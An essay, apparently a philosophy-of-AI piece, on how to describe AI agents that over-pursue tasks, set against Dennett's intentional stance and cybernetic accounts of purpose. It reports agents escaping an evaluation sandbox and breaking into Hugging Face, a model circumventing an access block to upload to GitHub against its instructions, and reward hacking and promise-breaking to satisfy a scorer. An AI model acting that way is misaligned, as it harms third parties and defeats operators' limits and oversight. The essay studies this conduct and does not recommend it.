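# Describing AI agents that over-pursue a task: intentional, behavioural and policy-level vocabularies

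## Over-pursuit of a task and three ways of describing it

An AI agent over-pursues a task when it keeps working towards the outcome despite consequences or breaches of limits that the people who set the task did not accept. Reports often explain this behaviour by a motive, such as that the agent wanted to finish or cared only about the test. Philosophers and computer scientists also have ways of describing it without motives, and some without mentioning a goal. The descriptions differ in what they allow a reader to predict and in what evidence could show them wrong.

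In a well-documented case from July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. During attempts to pass the evaluation, agents built on two OpenAI models left their closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to go there.

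### Words for one event

The most repeated description comes from OpenAI. In a statement of 21 July, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and wrote of "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The Turkish news agency Anadolu quoted "hyperfocused" unchanged. The South African technology site ITWeb added a hyphen and reported that the models "became" hyper-focused, though OpenAI had not described a change of state.

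The word "rogue" does not occur in OpenAI's statement, yet several outlets attributed it to the company. Fatimah (2026) did so in Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, as did a BBC headline cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* credited the claim to the company's blog post. Specialists disagreed about whether the word fitted. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected it because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", even if it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, without suggesting that the model had formed malicious goals of its own.

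The phrase "misspecified goals" comes from Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, who told Scientific American that the model "was just doing what it was optimized to do". His phrase places the fault with the people who defined success rather than with the agent. The journalist Carly Page argued against the word "rogue" in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, but then wrote that the models "simply wanted to find out more information" to complete their task. The same article quotes Daniel Hulme, of University College London, as saying that models have no intent.

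Motive words also appear in the technical accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the procedure that decides whether an agent has passed. OpenAI, in its technical report, called the actions a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the evaluation.

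These words lead to different expectations. If an agent had gone rogue, in the sense of rebelling, it should also act against OpenAI on unrelated tasks. If it only wanted a piece of information, it should stop once it has that information. If its goal was misspecified, a better specification should remove the behaviour.

### Agents, policies and scorers

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what could come next; repeated draws from those probabilities produce its output. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it, the result joins the text, and the model writes its next command with that result in view. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, a test of whether security agents stay within stated limits, write the record of such a run as a trajectory,

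τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_N, o_N),

where each a is an action and each o is the output that the agent reads afterwards.

The agent's policy maps everything it has seen so far to the probabilities of its possible next actions, written π(aₖ | instructions, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁). A complete list of these probabilities would specify how likely the agent is to do anything in any situation, without mentioning goals. Nobody can write out that list for a language model, so people have to summarise it, for example by saying that the agent "wanted to finish".

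Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or between actions. This text becomes part of the input to later steps, and investigators can often read it, but the policy produces it just as it produces the actions.

Part of the policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an automatic procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that actions from highly rewarded attempts become more likely. An evaluation also has a scorer, but its scores are not used to change the model. The agents in the July incident were under evaluation, so any tendency they had to seek high scores came from earlier training. Anything they took to be true of this particular scorer came from their instructions and from what they read during the evaluation.

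Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, overlaps with over-pursuit but is not the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. This is reward hacking, but the agent did not over-pursue the race. Over-pursuit can also occur without reward hacking, as when an agent goes too far on a task that nobody scores.

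### The marks of over-pursuit

Over-pursuit has four observable signs: the agent keeps trying after its attempts have failed; it uses more and more computation or time, or puts a growing burden on other people; it crosses limits; and it neither stops nor checks with anyone.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the July incident, gives a smaller example. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment, but a newer internal model often kept trying. In one case, its instructions allowed it to post the results of a benchmark run only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, while the benchmark's rules called for a public upload to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a way around the block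 on outside access, and made the upload. Earlier models had given up on that step. Asking the user which instruction applied would have resolved the conflict.

The July agents showed the same pattern on a larger scale. According to OpenAI, they rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier strategies as their reasoning went on. The company says it would prefer agents to ask for clarification or stop safely on such tasks.

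Persistence and heavy use of resources are, by themselves, weak evidence of over-pursuit. The hour of effort the internal model put into the unwanted upload might have looked like diligence if the user had permitted uploads to GitHub. The same model also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI attributes both its usefulness and its risks to its capacity for long unattended work.

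ScopeBench isolates this dependence on limits. Each of its 30 tasks is a dead end: the agent can reach the objective only through a particular kind of action. One version of the instructions leaves the agent free to take that action, and another forbids it, while the software, the objective and the scorer stay the same. In a task set in a fictional helpdesk, for instance, the restricted version tells the agent to avoid changing who owns a support ticket. Caldwell and colleagues write y(aₖ, τ, σ) = 1 if the action aₖ, read in the context of the trajectory τ, violates the stated scope σ, and 0 if it does not. The whole run then receives the label

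Y(τ, σ) = max over k of y(aₖ, τ, σ),

so that one forbidden action is enough. Since σ is an input to the function, an identical sequence of actions can count as competent work under one set of instructions and as a violation under another. Inspection of the trajectory alone cannot settle which it is. Under a stated scope, the eight models tested crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, which overstates what one should expect where a permitted route to the objective exists.

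The label requires no view about the agent's mind. A judge who reports a violation must cite an action and the clause it breaches, and reasoning about a forbidden action does not count unless the agent then acts. People seem able to apply such labels consistently. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates whole trajectories, human and model judges agreed on 97% of the sampled labels for unauthorised behaviour. Judging the whole trajectory matters because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to a result that nobody would have approved.

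Over-pursuit is easier to identify when the limits are written down, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list the actions that are off-limits, so an agent has to infer them from context. It can complete the task and still do damage by taking steps that were reasonable for the task but that the user never authorised. Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class, and the agent interfered with the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. Few people would think to forbid that in advance. People can disagree in good faith about where unwritten limits lie, and developers face this problem too. OpenAI's technical report concedes that hidden shortcuts are often exactly what one hopes an intelligent agent will find, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training.

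### Four meanings of "goal"

Nearly every account of the July incident refers to the agents' goal. The word can mean at least four things:

- the assigned task, which is what the instructions ask for, including any conditions on method;
- the rewarded outcome, which is whatever earned reward during training;
- the expected score, which is the outcome that the agent expects the scorer to pass;
- the behavioural tendency, which is the outcome towards which the agent's actions lead across varied circumstances.

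In a well-run system the four coincide, but training can separate the assigned task from the rewarded outcome. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the positive reward for the copy reinforced this behaviour.

An agent can also learn a behavioural tendency that differs from the outcome it was rewarded for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A tendency can even form around an object that has no use in the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a language-model agent had to reach a target. When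 a locked door was in the way and a key was available to open it, the agent succeeded every time. When the key was present but there was no door, it did slightly worse, and its routes differed markedly from those it took without the key. The proposed explanation, still a conjecture, is that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

The expected score is the hardest of the four to observe, since "expects" already sounds like a claim about beliefs. Højmark and colleagues tested it by training copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite accounts of what the scorer (which they call the grader) rewards. They used opposite accounts because a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that follows the scorer behave alike as long as the scorer rewards the intended behaviour. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke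 an explicit promise in order to complete a task in 87% of runs when the documents described a scorer that rewards completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty.

In the July incident, most of the agents involved already had the correct answer, obtained by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the score they expected differed from the one they would actually get. OpenAI found that many agents went on working against Hugging Face's systems for days, although this could not raise their score.

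Some of the public disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the word "goal". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as saying that the agent "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". OpenAI wrote that the actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both statements can be true if Ó hÉigeartaigh meant a passing result and OpenAI meant the task with its conditions. OpenAI's description fits the full assigned task better, because the instructions limited agents to one specified vulnerability, as Wijk and colleagues confirmed. Torr's remark about what the model "was optimized to do" concerns the rewarded outcome, and checking it would require examining the training runs as well as the events of July.

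### One act in three vocabularies

Take a single act from the incident: an agent already has the correct answer and continues to work on another company's systems.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and assuming that it acts rationally on them. In this vocabulary, one would write, "The agent wanted to pass, believed that the scorer would reject an answer found by cheating, and kept looking for a way to satisfy the scorer."

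Behavioural definitions treat goal-directedness as the degree to which an agent's behaviour is organised around reaching an outcome, without referring to beliefs or desires. A description in these terms would be "The agent's actions converged on a passing score, and when one method was blocked, it switched to another."

A policy-level description also leaves out the goal and includes only actions, frequencies and conditions: "In a certain share of runs on tasks that no model has solved, with a large allowance for reasoning, agents running this model continue to act outside the test environment after obtaining an answer." Replacing "a certain share" with a number requires a measured rate, known as a propensity.

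All three sentences could be true of the same agent, but different findings would count against each. The intentional sentence would be less credible if agents carried on the same way after reading the real scorer's code, which gave them no reason to expect a check on method. The behavioural claim of convergence would be wrong if the agents kept taking the same actions after a change made those actions useless for passing. The policy-level sentence would be wrong if new runs under the stated conditions produced a clearly different rate.

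## The intentional stance: predicting an agent from beliefs and desires

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many relevant variables, and people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, a player who knows the program assumes that every part will work as designed and follows the program's instructions to find the move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the rules and aims of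 chess, and expecting the machine to make it.

The design stance assumes that a system works as designed. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is optimal, so its predictions can fail even when nothing has broken, because the designers built a machine that plays badly. But a player can use the intentional stance without knowing anything about the program.

Someone taking the design stance would predict that a language-model agent will do its task within its instructions, because its developers trained it to. That prediction fails when the agent over-pursues the task, which may be one reason people turn to beliefs and desires to explain the behaviour.

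### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance. The interpreter decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The interpreter then predicts that the system will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

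The interpreter ascribes to the system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room could work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but normally has no interest in it, so the interpreter ascribes no belief about it. To ascribe a false belief, the interpreter has to explain how it arose from true ones. For example, a man believes there is a snake on the barstool because he believes, correctly, that he seems to see one. For desires, the interpreter starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does.

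Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It has read the test, changed the code and seen the test fail again. An interpreter ascribes to it the belief that the change did not work and the desire that the test pass, and predicts that it will try a different kind of change, but cannot predict the exact command. Dennett concedes the same limit for chess, where the stance rarely singles out one move but can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

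When a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the system knew or how much weight it gives each goal. They question its rationality last. If predictions keep failing, they give up the stance and look for regularities in how the system is built.

Interpreters have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, so a single act is limited evidence of either. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett accepted this circularity but thought that interpreters escape it over many cases, because a system generally has the beliefs and desires it ought to have. An agent's single attempt to get around a restriction likewise fits several combinations of belief and desire, including some in which the agent does not know about the restriction.

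### What makes an ascription true

According to Dennett, a system believes something if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used pictures made of dots to explain what sort of fact this is. Each picture has 900 dots, printed in alternating black and white blocks with some amount of random noise. One can transmit a picture exactly by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, a shorter message will do: ten black, ten white and so on, with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. For an exact description, one can write the condition as

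length(pattern) + length(exceptions) < length(full list).

As noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the shortened message is as long as the original, and then there is no pattern left to describe.

Dennett then moved to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the rule would require calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could look for its best move instead, and would usually predict correctly with a tiny fraction of the effort.

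People often accept some error in return for a short description, and how much they should accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. "It wanted to pass" is a short summary of an agent's conduct. A table of how often the agent behaved that way under different conditions is longer but may be more accurate. A reader of a news story may need only the summary, while an engineer deciding whether to give the agent access to a payment system has reason to want the table. Researchers have also compared predictions to develop formal measures of goal-directedness and to test goal-based models statistically against mechanical ones.

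Dennett separated the claim that intentional description captures a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. He considered the evidence for the first claim overwhelming, but thought the second remained a hypothesis. So an investigator who predicts an agent's actions well by ascribing a desire to pass has not shown that the model contains a representation of passing.

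### The thermostat and the lectern

This standard seems to count too many things as having beliefs. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature, and Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. He doubted that these states were about heat, since the same device, wired differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers give it more senses and more ways of acting, it fits fewer other jobs, and what its states are about becomes more definite. Dennett did not think real belief begins suddenly at any point in this process.

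*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, which it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different senses. The desire for food unites these behaviours, although no single physiological explanation covers all of them and only them. A thermostat's behaviour has no such variety. By this test, a desire to pass would be worth ascribing to an agent if it linked actions as different as rewriting code, searching documentation and asking a user for help, and no simpler mechanical account covered the same set.

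Dennett's lectern is a harder case for his own view. Suppose that the lectern in a lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that the ascription adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) adds that one successful prediction counts for almost nothing. The stance is justified when an interpreter can produce many varied predictions on demand and most of them prove correct, far more than would by chance.

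Ascribing beliefs and desires to an AI agent can be as uninformative as ascribing them to a lectern. If an investigator calls an agent obsessed with a task only because it tried forty times, the word "obsessed" predicts nothing new. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the ascription did give a new prediction. If the o3 checkpoint wanted whatever it believed the scorer would reward, changing its belief about the scorer should change its behaviour. Its behaviour did change sharply, and nobody could have inferred that change from one set of runs alone.

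### Why this is not behaviourism

Dennett takes behaviour as the evidence for belief, which can make his view look like a version of the psychologist B. F. Skinner's behaviourism. Skinner tried to predict bodily responses from physical stimuli without mentioning beliefs or desires, but Dennett argued that Skinner's experiments depended on that vocabulary. For example, a mouse might learn to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the experimenter then moves the bar an inch farther away, a law connecting the stimulus with a set of bodily movements would predict that the mouse takes four steps and jabs at the air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes pressing the bar brings food, would expect it to take a fifth step.

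Dennett argued that predicting behaviour can require knowing what the agent believes. A behaviourist might reply that the mouse has just learned to lower the bar by whatever movements it takes. Dennett's answer was an example in which experimenters train a man to press the button under the longer of two displays, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines of equal length look unequal. We can reliably predict that he will pick the line that looks longer to him, but if he had simply learned to pick what is in fact longer, the illusion would not affect him. This dependence on belief is hard to see in Skinner's box because the animal has only one sensible movement and almost no room for error about its surroundings.

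The agents in the July incident were in a similar position to the man looking at the arrowheads. Most already had the correct answer, and the actual scorer would have passed it. Someone predicting their behaviour from the real scoring rule alone would expect them to stop. They carried on, and their reasoning contained a mistaken expectation that the scorer would check their method.

Dennett agreed with Skinner that intentional explanation cannot be the foundation of psychology, because it assumes rationality rather than explaining it. He compared it to a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by describing a mechanism that involves no further intelligent reader or decision-maker. Likewise, "it kept going because it wanted to pass" still leaves us to explain how training and the network's computations produce such persistence.

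### From predictive success to a real desire

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires works. An interpreter could call them "belief-analogues" and arrive at the same predictions. By 1981 he was arguing that a system which the stance predicts well enough really does have them. One can set out the argument as follows:

1. For some systems, the intentional stance yields many varied and reliable predictions that no other practical method yields.
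2. Such success depends on a real pattern in the system's behaviour.
3. Whether the pattern exists does not depend on who is looking or how clever they are.
4. To have a desire is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that desire.
5. So if the most predictive interpretation of such a system includes a desire, the system really has that desire.

How far the opening premise holds for a given agent has to be tested, and the lectern example shows how it could fail. To support the third premise, Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and so can predict us without attributing beliefs to us. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each movement of his fingers. But they miss something real unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the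 market. Dennett concludes that this pattern is real even for observers who can do the physics.

Most objections target the fourth premise, a philosophical thesis about what desires are. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider two kinds of evidence: a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether models converse for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer. On Dennett's view, an interpreter could settle that by testing how well such reasons predict the model's behaviour.

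Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to show that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every conversation that a person could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is unimaginably long but finite. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The example is also a problem for the intentional stance's account of desire. If the programmers chose replies that suited an imaginary Aunt Bertha, one could predict the machine's conversation from her wishes, although the machine seems to have no wishes.

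Dennett replied that we learn little about minds from the mere logical possibility of such a machine. If physicists found an object that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet, explaining it would be more urgent than deciding what to call it. He also denied that looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness, since someone had to do the intelligent work and it matters little when. Navigators carry tables of calculations worked out in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty remarks for future conversations, they would still have been his.

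Block had already argued that a pun from the lookup machine belongs to the programmer who thought of it, just as a player who faces two grandmasters at once, and passes each one's moves to the other, plays brilliantly without being clever. Dennett's point about timing does not rebut this argument, because Wilde, unlike the machine, prepared his own remarks. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behavioural view differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the process behind it, shows that it lacks intelligence.

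Block's objection does not apply directly to language models, because they generate new text, but a related doubt does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models only transmit what people have written. They argue that even new text may inherit its meaning from human text, but that cases in which models refer to new things pose a separate challenge. Agents are even harder to compare to a library, because they act on results that nobody wrote down in advance and change course when those results are bad.

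Other critics accuse Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs and desires are useful fictions. He answers that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is objective. In *Real Patterns* he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which can't be found by taking an object apart but do summarise real forces. Beliefs can also be part of testable causal explanations. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign would draw different crowds in New York and Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts the difference better than its colour or lettering. Dennett called his position "mild realism" and declined to say whether it was ultimately realism or instrumentalism.

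His reply shows that evidence can count for or against an ascription. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a desire requires a particular kind of inner state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, an agent that writes "I want to pass" has not literally reported a desire, however well ascribing that desire to it predicts its next action.

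Another problem is that rival interpretations of the same agent can both succeed. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella from different sets of beliefs and desires. Both do well over the long run, but they disagree on some important occasions, including whether she will kill herself, and each treats their own failures as noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thought the disagreement could go deeper, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. Even so, he thought there might be no further fact about which of them had found Ella's real beliefs. He still held that many interpretations fail outright, or survive only through increasingly far-fetched excuses.

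Two investigators could likewise disagree about what an agent wanted. One says it wanted a passing score, and the other says it wanted to complete the work as it understood it. They will predict the same behaviour on most ordinary tasks, where the agent passes by finishing the work. Their predictions would differ on tasks where the scorer rewards an incomplete answer. If neither interpretation predicted the agent's behaviour better across many such tasks, Dennett would allow that the question of what the agent really wanted might have no answer.

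### Which entity has the belief?

Dennett could point to the chess computer whose moves he wanted to predict, but it is harder to say what the corresponding object is for a language model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread across machines, and the thread of a particular conversation. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the thread and its memory. Congdon finds the question reasonable but ultimately unproductive.

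The choice matters for predicting over-pursuit because the candidates contain different information. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in every run, so they contain nothing about what one agent read this morning. An interpreter should ascribe to them only what holds across runs, such as the beliefs about scorers that Højmark and colleagues instilled by further training. An agent's belief that this scorer will check its method may come from a file it has just opened. That belief belongs to the run, so another run of the same model may lack it.

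A model can also play a character. If its instructions cast it as a ruthless hacker, a desire ascribed to the hacker predicts its behaviour only while it stays in the role. An interpreter can test whether the hacker's desires explain the over-pursuit by changing the role. If the model still over-pursues the same task when cast as a cautious accountant, the hacker's supposed motives were a poor explanation.

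Runs that exchange messages can carry out a plan that none of them holds in full, and ascribing the plan to the group may then predict more than ascribing parts of it to each run. But the other runs may not know what one of them has found out. People who write that "the model wanted" to see the scorer's code may mean a tendency of the weights, which other runs should also show, or something that happened in particular runs. Dennett's test suggests ascribing each belief or desire to whichever entity makes the ascription most predictive, which may not be the same entity every time.

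### When the price becomes absurd

The intentional stance can accommodate some of the July agents' persistence after they had the answer. In Dennett's 1971 usage, a rational agent does what is best for its goals given its information, so great effort is not irrational in itself. An agent that expects the scorer to reject its answer has a reason to keep working, even if the expectation is false.

The expectation does not explain why passing mattered so much to the agents. An interpreter could suppose that they valued a pass above their instructions and above the harm to another company, but this conflicts with Dennett's rule of ascribing to a system the desires it ought to have. An agent built to serve its operators ought to want the task done within their limits. Natural selection gives some grounds for assuming that an animal wants food and safety. The nearest equivalent for a language model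 is its training reward, which shaped its behaviour on the training tasks but did not guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere.

If the model had an enormous desire to pass, we would also expect it to sacrifice a lot to pass other evaluations, and seldom to give up while it had anything left to try. If it gives up readily elsewhere, an interpreter can still say that it especially wanted to pass this evaluation, but then, as with the lectern, the attributed desire doesn't help predict anything we didn't already know.

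At some point it becomes more useful to stop assuming that an agent is rational. Dennett mentions the duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. People may say the duckling "believes" this thing is its mother, but they use scare quotes, and they hedge more as the behaviour becomes less adaptable. If an agent repeats an action that has clearly become useless, a design-stance explanation may predict its behaviour better, such as that training often rewarded persistence and seldom rewarded stopping. An agent can also be only partly adaptable. It may switch methods sensibly whenever one fails, so that the intentional stance predicts its choice of methods, but still have no sensible point at which it gives up.

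The intentional stance is hardest to apply when an agent writes that further work cannot affect its score and then continues for the sake of the score. Dennett discussed the same difficulty in people who say they hold contradictory beliefs. The interpreter must either accept the statement and treat the system as irrational, or assume the system is rational and conclude that the statement does not mean what it appears to mean. Dennett thought that no coherent description in terms of beliefs and desires was possible in such a case, and that anyone who wanted to predict the system's behaviour had to turn to its design or its physical workings.

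## Definitions of goal-directedness that refer only to behaviour

Under behavioural definitions, goal-directedness depends only on how steadily an agent's actions lead towards one outcome. An agent may therefore give contradictory reasons for its actions and still count as goal-directed.

### Feedback and the stopping point

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted a definition of purpose that would cover machines as well as animals. They considered only what an object does to its surroundings and how outside events affect it, not its internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

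"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, is not directed to any final condition.

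Rosenblueth and his co-authors added that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that restrain movement that would otherwise overshoot it. A machine that steers towards a moving light may correct its course too strongly, swing past the light, correct even more strongly in the other direction and finally miss. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

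Purpose on this account therefore includes stopping at the right point, and over-pursuit can look like a failure of feedback. It can also occur when an agent has excellent feedback about its task but none about the harm its work does to other people. For example, the agent can see from a failing test how much work remains, while nothing it reads shows that harm.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to identify goals by how a system copes with varied circumstances. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* takes the concept of plasticity from R. B. Braithwaite's 1947 work. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Ernest Nagel's version. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system can reach it by different routes or from different starting points. The behaviour is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something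 threatens to prevent the outcome.

Bedau's example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the blood is again about 90% water. One could test a coding agent similarly, by moving the bug to another file or removing a tool, then checking whether the agent still gets the program to work. The tester would not need to read the agent's chain of thought.

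A marble in a bowl also meets this kind of behavioural definition, because it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, so he added the requirement that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature vary independently, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. A steel pendulum above a magnet would meet even a requirement for two independent restoring forces, gravity and magnetism.

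Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is built, not just from the laws of nature. For example, a governor regulates a steam engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. But a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, since it stops returning if the bowl shatters.

A defender could stop looking for a further condition and say that whether a system has goals depends partly on human interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals even though nobody has taken an interest in them, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal. He thinks the definitions keep failing because they try to define goals without reference to value. Whether or not he is right about goals in general, over-pursuit does involve a standard of value, namely the downsides that people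 were prepared to accept.

### The wasp at its burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* became a standard example of behaviour that only looks purposeful. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, and then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, one wasp did this forty times. Dennett retold the story over three decades, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine.

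Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, reviewed the original experiments and found that their results were mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre saw one wasp repeat her visit forty times, but when he tested a second colony of the same species, the wasps soon began to drag the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found that their wasp abandoned the routine after four to seven repetitions. In the largest study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, and nine gave up searching or did not finish for other reasons.

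Repeating the visit may also be useful. Some species turn round inside the burrow so that they can pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought the routine kept prey from getting stuck. An observer who doesn't know this will think the repetition is stupid, though it may be a sensible precaution.

The number of attempts is an equally poor guide to whether an AI agent is goal-directed. An agent that sends the same failing command forty times resembles Fabre's wasp, while one that tries forty different methods shows plasticity. Current agents do get into loops. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of long computational-biology tasks, used a language model to label how each attempt failed. Loops of repeated retries were about 2.2 times as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts, and none occurred in the 65 highest-scoring attempts. Such loops are quite different from over-pursuing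 a task by finding new methods.

An agent that repeats an action exactly is not necessarily following a rigid routine, since retrying a download makes sense when the server is busy. An experimenter can test this by making the repetition useless, for instance by removing the file from the server and letting the agent see that it is gone. If the agent then looks for the file elsewhere, it was not stuck in a routine.

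### Scheffler's two objections

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for accounts of this kind. One is that the goal may not exist. Suppose a cat waits at a mouse hole after the mouse has left. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but the 1943 definition requires its behaviour to be correlated with one, and there is no mouse.

Appealing to plasticity helps here, because the cat would catch a mouse in many other circumstances. The goal then depends on what would happen across a range of cases, and somebody has to choose the range. No choice of range will help when success is impossible in every case, as it is for an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine.

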